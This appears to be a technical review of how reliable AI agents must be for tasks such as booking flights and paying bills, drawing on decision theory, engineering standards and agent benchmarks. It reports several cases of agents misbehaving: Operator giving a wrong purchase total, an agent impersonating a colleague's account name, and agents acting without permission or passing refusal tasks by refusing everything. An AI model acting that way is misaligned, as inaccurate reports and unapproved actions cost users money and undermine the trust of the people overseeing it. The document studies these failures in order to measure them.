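The break-even rule has an ancestor in pattern recognition. C. K. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described when a system that sorts inputs into classes, such as a machine that reads printed characters, should decline to decide. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, express the threshold through the costs of a correct decision (w_c), an error (w_e) and a refusal (w_r). The system should refuse when its chance of being wrong exceeds

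(w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c)

For an agent, a refusal costs nothing, an error costs c + L, and a correct result costs c − B, which is negative because the user gains. Substituting these costs gives (B − c)/(B + L), which is one minus the required success rate.

Chow's rule applies the threshold to each case separately, so an agent whose average success rate is too low can still be worth using if it declines the cases where its success rate falls below the threshold. Suppose that 80 of every 100 flight requests are simple and the agent gets 99% of them right, while the other 20 involve several airlines and it gets 60% of those right. Its average is 91.2%, below the 96% it needs, and it would lose the user $3,000 over all 100 bookings. If its job is narrowed to the 80 simple requests, it gains the user $1,500.

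When the agent has to tell simple requests from complicated ones, it needs a good estimate of its chance of success. Guan and colleagues point out that Chow's rule is optimal only if these probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. To deal with errors in the probabilities, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes separate thresholds for different classes of input. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than older models' did. But on a test of general assistant tasks, recent models were no better than older ones at giving their correct results higher confidence than their wrong ones. If the flight agent reported 91% confidence in each of its 100 bookings, Chow's rule would make it decline them all.

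Developers can also use the rule in training and testing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This penalty corresponds to L/B. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of three points, the ratio for groceries, and a threshold of 96% gives 24 points, the ratio for the flight.

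A model trained under one fixed penalty may not adjust when the stakes change. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states, which an earlier method had failed to do. The paper covers question answering, and an agent would have to apply the same judgement to actions.

### How engineers set failure rates by consequence

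Aviation regulators have long required failures to be rarer where the consequences are worse. US rules for large aircraft do this, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1A*. The break-even rule does the same when L is large, because the tolerable failure rate is then about B/L, which falls as L rises.

The FAA's target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives such a number from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and allows each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. The builder of an AI agent can divide its failure limit in the same way. If a bill-paying agent may fail once in 1,000 payments and there are ten equally costly ways for it to fail,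 each can happen only once in 10,000 payments.

Industrial engineers use four safety integrity levels for protective systems such as an emergency shutdown. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives these ranges:

| Level | Chance of failing when the plant needs it | Equivalent success rate | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 90% to 99% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
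| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The top two levels span three to five nines, but a builder can't just copy the numbers, because an agent may act much more often than a shutdown system. A shutdown system may have to act only once in ten years. If it fails one time in 1,000, the plant has an accident about once in 10,000 years. An agent that pays ten bills a month and fails at the same rate will misdirect a payment about every eight years.

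These targets also leave out B. Under the break-even rule, a more valuable task justifies a higher failure rate, but an airline can't justify more crashes by charging more for tickets. Leaving out B makes sense when a failure would kill people who never agreed to the trade. A target of one failure in a billion would be excessive for a $2 errand, because it would be the break-even rate only if each failure cost about $2 billion.

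Rabanser and colleagues also caution that a classical failure rate requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. An agent may encounter websites and instructions that its designers never considered, and it may reach the right result in an unsafe way. A success rate of 99.9% means little unless the builder also states which bills, websites and mistakes it covers.

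### When three to five nines is the right target

Rabanser and colleagues proposed three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) for high-stakes autonomous work. They were answering the possible objection that, if an agent is accurate enough, it no longer matters whether its failures are predictable. Their range is therefore the accuracy at which a builder could stop worrying about the pattern of failures. An agent that fails in predictable ways might be usable at a lower success rate.

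By the break-even rule, an agent that is free to use needs a 99.9% success rate when a failure costs about 1,000 times what a success is worth, and 99.999% when a failure costs about 100,000 times that value. For a task that saves the user $2, those losses are about $2,000 and $200,000. For one that saves $25, they are about $25,000 and $2.5 million.

The rent payment is at the bottom of the range. Work on live telecommunications networks may belong at the top, because one wrong change can cut off customers who had nothing to do with the task. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent there must leave every existing service intact with "carrier-grade" reliability, which engineers commonly take to mean five nines (99.999%). Agents damaged no existing service in the pilot, which the researchers credit to how the network isolated customers from one another. But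 the pilot ran at most 20 trials per interface type, far too few to show a damage rate as low as one in 100,000.

A 99.9% requirement would be much too strict for the other three tasks, though only the flight could plausibly count as high-stakes. That requirement can be too strict even when a failure is expensive. If an agent prepares a tax return that would otherwise cost $500, and a failure costs $5,000 in penalties and corrections, the required success rate is 91%. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting a separate target for each workflow. It uses a target of 76% in its worked example, an audit of past patient records in which clinicians review some of the agent's verdicts.

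Five nines (99.999%) can also be too low. Suppose that choosing a substitute for an out-of-stock item saves a shopper trouble worth 50 cents, but a substitute containing an allergen does $1 million of harm. The benefits outweigh the harm only if the agent makes fewer than one such mistake in two million substitutions, which requires a success rate above six nines. Few builders could show that an agent meets that standard.

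A builder also has to decide which failures must be that rare. Bracciale and colleagues score whether an agent finishes its task separately from whether it damages anything else, and the same distinction applies to paying the rent. Suppose an agent pays 90% of bills correctly, sends one in 2,000 to the wrong account, and otherwise stops and reports that it could not pay, which costs the user $1 in time. On average, each bill gains the user $1.80 from successful payments and loses them 10 cents from stops and $1 from misdirected payments. That leaves a gain of about 70 cents per bill, even though the agent's success rate is far below 99.9%, because it needs 99.9% reliability only at not sending money to the wrong account.

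### Risk aversion and losses to other people

Under the break-even rule, a 0.1% chance of losing $2,000 is equivalent to a certain loss of $2, but few households see it that way. If an agent pays the rent every month for ten years with a success rate of exactly 99.9%, the user saves $240 worth of time and has an 11% chance of losing at least one month's rent. This is an even trade under the rule, but someone with little money in the bank would be sensible to refuse it.

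Economists often model such caution by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. On that assumption, a household with $100,000 can still accept about one misdirected payment in 1,000. With $4,000, it can accept only one in 1,400, and with $2,100, which the mistake would almost wipe out, only one in 3,200. The simple rule is therefore adequate when the loss is small compared with what the user owns, but becomes too lax as the loss approaches all of it.

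A builder can also limit the worst losses. Chatrath and colleagues allow a second limit alongside the target success rate, for example on *conditional value at risk*, the average loss across a chosen share of the worst cases. If an agent misdirects one $2,000 payment in 1,000, the average loss in the worst 1% of payments is $200. A household that wanted to keep that average below $50 would need an agent that misdirects fewer than one payment in 4,000.

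The required success rate also depends on whose losses the builder counts. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workplace delegation with separate gains from success and losses from failure for the worker and the institution. Suppose an agent that sends invoices saves $10 of effort, and a mistake costs the employee $20 in time but the company $990 in lost business. The employee would use the agent at any success rate above 67%, while the company would want at least 99%.

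The gap can be wider still when a stranger or a patient bears the loss. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of diagnostic errors from malpractice payouts. They use an average payout of $500,000 and estimate that one lawsuit arises for every 100,000 diagnoses, that two-thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error, and that doctors make one error in 100 diagnoses. On these figures, only about one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so the average error costs about $333. This average counts the harm to patients who never sue as zero.

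If an AI tool saved $20 of a doctor's time per diagnosis, a clinic that used the $333 figure could accept an error rate six percentage points above the doctor's, or about 7%. If it instead counted the harm to misdiagnosed patients, and that averaged $20,000 each, the margin would fall to 0.1 points and the acceptable error rate to 1.1%. A clinic that counted only its payouts could therefore save money with a tool that misdiagnosed almost seven times as many patients as its doctors did.

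## Estimating how errors add up over a long task

To book a flight, an agent has to search, pick the dates, enter the passenger's details and pay, and a mistake at any point can spoil the booking. The simplest way to estimate how mistakes add up is to assume that a task has n steps, that each step succeeds with the same probability p regardless of the others, and that one failed step ruins the task. The task then succeeds with probability p^n.

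If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 10-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a 20-step task 82% of the time. By step 69, the chance of having made no mistake is below one half. A builder can also use the formula to work out how reliable each step must be. Booking the flight requires a 96% success rate, so if it takes 20 steps, each must succeed 99.8% of the time. Paying the rent requires 99.9%, so if it takes ten steps, each must succeed 99.99% of the time.

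Real steps differ in difficulty, one mistake can lead to others, and agents sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, therefore use p^n as a baseline, not as a description of how agents behave. In their example, an agent gets single code repairs right 80% of the time, so p^n predicts that it will complete four in a row 41% of the time. If it completes all four about that often, the long task is no harder than the single-repair results would suggest. If it completes them only 10% of the time, something about the longer task is causing extra failures, and finding the cause takes further experiments.

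### What correlated errors do

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that long tasks fail more often than p^n predicts because errors are positively correlated. They say that an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it.

Positive correlation actually has the opposite effect. Suppose each of two steps fails with probability e. Then

P(both succeed) = (1 − e)² + covariance

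where the covariance is positive if the two steps tend to succeed or fail together. With e at 10%, both steps succeed 81% of the time if they are independent. If they always fail together, the covariance is 0.09 and both succeed 90% of the time. For ten such steps, the gap is between 35% and 90%. Correlation packs the same number of errors into fewer runs, so more runs have no errors at all.

The results in *Beyond pass@1* are also more mixed than the argument suggests. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks. They predicted success rates by treating a medium task (5 to 30 minutes of human work) as two short tasks in a row, and a long one (30 minutes to two hours) as four. On medium tasks, six of the ten models did worse than predicted. But applying the same calculation to all ten models on long tasks shows that eight did better than predicted. The average success rate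 levelled off, at 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

Where models did fall short, the more likely reason is that longer tasks contain harder work. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing its first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on the longest. These failures could not have spread from an earlier subtask, so the increase more likely means that the longest tasks were harder from the start. Khanal and colleagues instead take it as a sign of correlated errors.

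Human working time is also a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight steps, while programming tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average share of the work that models completed fell from 90% to 44% in programming, but only from 74% to 71% in document processing.

### Chains of 20 subtasks

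*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the independence assumption more directly. The researchers work at Postman, a company that makes tools for APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. They generated 13 simulated online services, most with a sequence of 20 subtasks. In one subtask, a request fails because a login has expired, and the agent has to renew the login, fetch a reading and report it. Software then checks the state of the service and the agent's answer. The researchers gave 19 models the subtasks one at a time and in chains of up to 20, with five attempts at each.

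The models passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of 20-subtask chains. Wan and colleagues estimated that they would have passed 41% of the chains if success on each subtask were independent of the others. They calculated this by multiplying each model's success rates on the single subtasks of each service, then averaging the results. The 74% excludes two services in which no model ever passed the full chain, possibly because the instructions did not mention everything the software checked. Including them lowers the pass rate to 61%.

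Wan and colleagues warn that lenient grading explains part of the 33-point gap. The software checks only the last subtask in a chain and the earlier ones that affect the result, so a run can skip others and still pass. Half of the successful runs on 20-subtask chains made no more than about 14 calls. If a chain doesn't require 20 successes, multiplying 20 success rates gives too low a prediction. The researchers think the rest of the gap comes from correlation, because a model that can handle a service's early subtasks tends to handle its later ones too. They did not measure how much each explanation contributes. The experiment is therefore good evidence against estimating a chain's success rate by multiplying, but weaker evidence about how strongly agents' errors are correlated.

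Of the 219 failed runs behind the 74% figure, 169 came from two of the nine services. On the other seven, the models passed about 92% of the full chains, almost the same rate as on single subtasks. A builder would have gained far more by excluding those two services than by making every chain a little shorter. Choosing which services to drop after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit, but a narrow scope is worthwhile when failures are concentrated like this.

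In nearly all of those 169 runs, the agent left the service in the right state and then gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Operator did something similar when it bought the eggs and reported the wrong total.

Averages also hide how much the models differed in consistency across the five attempts at each task. The share of tasks that a model passed at least once (pass@5) ranged from 85% to 92%, while the share it passed all five times (pass^5) ranged from 42% to 86%. The second measure matters more for an agent that spends money, because a user can't make five purchases and keep only the best one.

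Even the least consistent model, like agent A in the earlier example, could do some tasks dependably and others hardly at all. It passed 68.5% of attempts on average. If every attempt had been equally likely to fail, it would have passed all five attempts on only 15% of tasks, but it did so on 42%.

### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that agents repair

One mistake can make later steps harder, but this alone does not lower the task's success rate below p^n. Suppose an agent succeeds at the first step 90% of the time. At the second, it succeeds 90% of the time after a success but only 50% of the time after a failure. Both steps succeed 81% of the time, which is p^n for two steps at a 90% success rate. The extra failures at the second step make no difference because they occur only when the task has already failed.

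A spreading mistake does lower the success rate if the agent could otherwise have repaired it, or if a step passes its own check but leaves a problem behind. Peng and colleagues describe ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same code. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs the same systems could fix when starting from correct code. These are success rates per bug, so they can't be compared directly with p^n for a whole chain, but they show how much an agent's own changes can hinder its later work.

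Errors add up more slowly when an agent can repair them. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but finds and repairs 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. Its chance of success then falls below one half at step 693 instead of step 69.

An agent can only repair a mistake before it becomes irreversible. In the 20-step flight booking, perhaps only the last step, paying, is irreversible. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole booking succeeds 82% of the time. If the agent also reviews the booking before it pays and repairs nine out of ten earlier mistakes, the rate rises to 97%, just above the 96% needed for the flight booking.

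Agents often miss the chance to correct an error before it causes a failure. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error that led to the failure typically first appeared about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

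In a separate run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their sample excluded any run in which an agent repaired its mistake and finished the job. Their figures therefore don't show how often agents recover.

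### Time horizons

Much of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate such as 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks and estimates the length of the rest. It then has each model attempt each task several times and fits the curve

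success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length, nor does it mean that the agent can work unattended for that long. METR counts separate tasks individually, so a year of weekly grocery orders would be 52 short tasks, not one long one.

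METR's estimates have become less precise as models have become too capable for its tasks. Early in 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR published its newest update on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly but were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

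Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more certain than estimates of how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the older analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

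### Ord's half-life and his retraction

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. This rule is simpler than METR's own curve and seemed to fit METR's data about as well. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, after no failure so far, the *hazard rate*. If it is constant, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, equal to its 50% horizon. This is p^n with minutes in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

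The rule converts a 50% horizon into a stricter one. The 80% horizon is about a third as long, the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth as long, and each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's rule gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, within the margin of error. The rule fitted human experts less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

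In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which a parameter, k, sets whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that agents do better than a half-life predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. This makes the 99% horizon even shorter than a half-life predicts, which is a problem for anyone who needs high reliability.

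### Why the curve cannot settle the question

The hazard on the curve may fall only because the curve combines easy and hard tasks. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks. It succeeds at 29% of eight-hour tasks, and nearly all those successes are on easy ones. A single half-life that matched the one-hour result would give 7% at eight hours. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

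Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026). A time-horizon curve of the usual shape can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however accurately METR measures the curve. If the slope is less than 1, the curve can't rule out a constant or falling hazard either.

Running the same task twice can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 56% of the time, as often as a single run of a two-hour task. Zhao showed that a constant hazard produces this match. If all tasks were equally hard and the hazard really fell, both runs would succeed only 51% of the time, less often than a single run of a task twice as long. If the hazard rose, both runs would succeed more often than the single longer run.

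The method depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed from METR's data. Repeated runs of a task must be independent, the mix of easy and hard tasks must not change with length, and a one-hour task must behave like the first hour of a longer one. Under these and some more technical assumptions, Zhao found no model for which METR's data showed a falling hazard. The first data release suggested a rising hazard for its five strongest models. In the second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

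A rising hazard could mean that errors build up as an agent works, but it could also mean that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), lists whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks as an open problem.

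### From a 50% horizon to 99%

METR does not publish 99% horizons. It says it would need many more tasks to measure them, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. If a model really fails once in 100 attempts, one broken task in 100 would double its apparent failure rate.

Failures on easy tasks distort the published figures. In a later analysis of its own method, METR recalculated the results for Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Both changed because the few failures on very short tasks had flattened the whole curve of success rate against task length.

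Anyone who wants a 99% horizon therefore has to extrapolate. For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, METR's curve with a slope of 1 gives a 99% horizon of about 5 minutes (480 minutes divided by 99). A constant hazard gives about 7 minutes, and a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives 25 seconds. The slope matters as much as the type of curve. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, which implies a slope of about 0.6 on METR's curve. With that slope, the eight-hour agent's 99% horizon is 14 seconds. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and the estimates here range from 14 seconds to about 7 minutes.

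The same extrapolation gives success rates for the four tasks, if the time the agent saves is the time a person would need.

| Task | Human time | Required success rate | METR's curve, slope 1 | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 10 minutes | 75% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 93% |
| Restaurant | 20 minutes | 67% | 96.0% | 97.2% | 90% |
| Flight | 50 minutes | 96% | 90.6% | 93.0% | 84% |
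| Bill | 4 minutes | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 96% |

On all three curves, the agent is reliable enough for the groceries and the restaurant but not for the flight or the bill. The bill is the shortest task and has the highest predicted success rate, but the agent is still not reliable enough for it because a mistake costs so much. Shortening a task does not help much if the remaining steps include the one where a mistake is expensive.

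The individual percentages are very uncertain. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an agent may find a booking website much easier or harder than a programming task of the same length. The differences between the percentages for short tasks may not be real. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Cutting a 20-minute job to 5 minutes may therefore make an agent only slightly more reliable.

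Some failures may be unrelated to the length of the task. For one of its alternative curves, METR assumes that a model fails one attempt in 200 however easy the task is, a figure loosely based on how often people make mistakes at trivial tasks. An agent with that limit would succeed at most 99.5% of the time, below the 99.9% that the rent payment requires, even if the payment took very few steps.

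## Testing whether an agent meets the requirement

The success rates at the end of the last section were extrapolated from programming tasks. To find out whether an agent books flights well enough, a builder has to have it book many flights on a copy of a booking site, where no real money is spent, and count the errors.

The builder should decide what counts as a failure before the first run. For the flight, failures include a connection too short to make and a purchase the user never approved, even if the ticket matches the request.

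### The test in order

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that many well-known tests of tool-using models run each task once under ideal conditions. A builder needs more information than these tests provide, and can get it in six steps.

The builder first chooses test tasks of the same kinds, and in the same proportions, as users' real requests. The flight agent in the earlier example got 99% of simple requests right but only 91% of all requests, so a test made up only of simple requests would overstate its reliability.

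The agent then attempts each task several times from the same starting point. One success is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds at a task half the time will often succeed on the first attempt, but has only a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Next, the builder varies the wording, because users will phrase the same request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that books correctly when the user wants to leave on "Friday morning" but picks the wrong date for "Friday AM".

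Next, the builder makes the tools fail, with pages that time out, searches that return errors, and dates in a new format. For an agent that makes payments, the most useful fault to test is probably a payment page that times out after the payment has gone through, because an agent that just tries again will buy two tickets.

A test should score the severity of failures separately from the success rate. At a 96% success rate, an agent fails on 40 of 1,000 bookings. Those failures cost $40 in total if the agent always stops and wastes $1 of the user's time, but $16,000 if it always buys a $400 ticket for the wrong date. The builder should score severity from the actual bookings and charges, because an agent's own report can be wrong, as Operator's was about the price of the eggs.

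Finally, the builder repeats the test whenever the model changes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) extends this to changes in prompts, tools, policies and workflows. It recommends documenting each change and retesting whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

### pass@k and pass^k

An evaluator can summarise repeated runs of the same task in two ways. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. The two agents from the beginning of this report show how much the two measures can differ. Agent A always completes nine kinds of errand and always fails at the tenth, while agent B fails at random on one errand in ten.

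| | Average success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Agent B | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

Agent B is almost perfect on pass@5, because it will eventually manage any errand, but it does much worse than agent A on pass^5. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the working attempt out of several, but it doesn't suit purchases.

A builder who has run each task n times can estimate both measures for any k up to n. If c of the n runs succeeded, then

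pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs of one task. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of them contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed rate of 80% would give 51%, and that shortcut is too high on average.

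*E-Bench* (2026), a test of 11 models on multi-step work in software products, shows the gap in recent models. Kimi K3 had the highest average success rate, 73.8%. Over three runs per task, it succeeded at least once on 87.6% of tasks (pass@3) and every time on 58.8% (pass^3). It failed every time on about 12% and had mixed results on about 29%.

### τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulated customer-service test from the company Sierra, introduced pass^k. The agent works for a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. The agent passes if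 it leaves the database in exactly the right state and its messages contain the figures the customer needed.

Yao and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency because a customer-service agent handles the same request from many customers, who phrase it differently. The simulated customer varies its wording from run to run, so repeated runs test whether the agent can handle those differences. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally likely to fail, its pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power), so its failures were partly concentrated in particular tasks, as agent A's are.

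Sierra has since extended the test, and recent scores depend heavily on the kind of business:

- On airline tasks, GPT-5.1 led with 80.0% on 20 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to models at many hosting companies.
- On telephone support, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 99.3% in LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* ranking, which uses figures that developers report themselves.
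- On banking, the best model when Sierra launched the tasks was GPT-5.2, with about 25%, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement. It reached only 40% when the researchers handed it the exact documents it needed. OpenAI has released several newer models since.

These scores come from different models and dates, so they don't rank the three jobs precisely. But a bank that relied on the telephone-support score would probably be badly misled. OpenRouter also finds that a model's score can vary with the company hosting it, so changing hosts is another reason to retest.

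Some failures in these tests result from errors in the tests themselves. *SABER* (2025) audited the original tasks and found contradictory airline policies and vague instructions, such as a customer who asks to pay "with the credit card" when several are on file. Rabanser and colleagues, citing that audit, count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty. Princeton's *Benchmark* page describes the faults: answer keys with the wrong passenger details, answer keys that require a cancellation the policy forbids, and tasks set on dates that have already passed. Sierra has corrected many of these errors in the newest version of the test.

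Other problems come from how the software grades. OpenRouter gives the example of an agent that reports savings of $23,552.50 and fails because the checker looks for the text "23553". On tasks where refusing is correct, an agent passes if it changes nothing, even if it refuses every request it gets. The simulated customer can also end the conversation too early or reveal its hidden instructions. In OpenRouter's ranking, 39 of the 141 entries score between 75% and 80%, and none scores higher. Many models may fail the same hard tasks, or the test may not allow scores much higher than this.

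This kind of test can pass an agent that acts without permission, which is the flaw that matters most for agents that spend money. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this at the start. An agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy, but it can still pass because the database ends up in the right state. If Operator had bought the right eggs at the right price without permission, the test would have counted that as a success.

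### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues carried out most of the six steps. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were the 26 airline tasks that remained after the audit of τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

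The study divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The main measure of consistency is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The first version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, uses the corrected one and shows scores from 0.55 to 0.87. With only five runs these figures are somewhat flattering. An agent with an even chance on every task should score 0, but chance agreement between its runs would give it about 0.2 on average.

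The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. For the rewording test, GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent succeeded about a quarter less often when the wording changed but the meaning did not.

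Tool faults seemed to do less damage, and 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but have trouble with wording. Their method may explain part of this. The test software triggered a fault in 20% of calls. According to the published outline of the code, it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have returned a lasting fault to the agent. A test of how an agent handles a broken payment page needs to let the fault reach the agent.

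To measure predictability, the researchers asked each model after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100%. They scored the answers with

predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The improved calibration of recent models, mentioned earlier, doesn't mean that they can tell their successes from their failures. If someone picks one success and one failure at random, the agent should have been more confident about the success. On the dashboard, this happened between 54% and 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The most accurate agent, with a success rate of 80%, was at 54%. A user could not rely on its stated confidence to decide which bookings to check.

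To measure safety, the researchers had GPT-4o read the records of the runs and look for broken rules. On τ-bench, the rules covered unauthorised changes, incorrect amounts, identity checks and customers who talk the agent out of its policy. The newest models broke far fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. A model judging the runs also makes mistakes, which the researchers list among the study's limitations.

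Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while success rates rose quickly. Progress was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In late November 2026 the dashboard still showed the same 15 agents, the newest from April and May, so the conclusion may not hold for later models.

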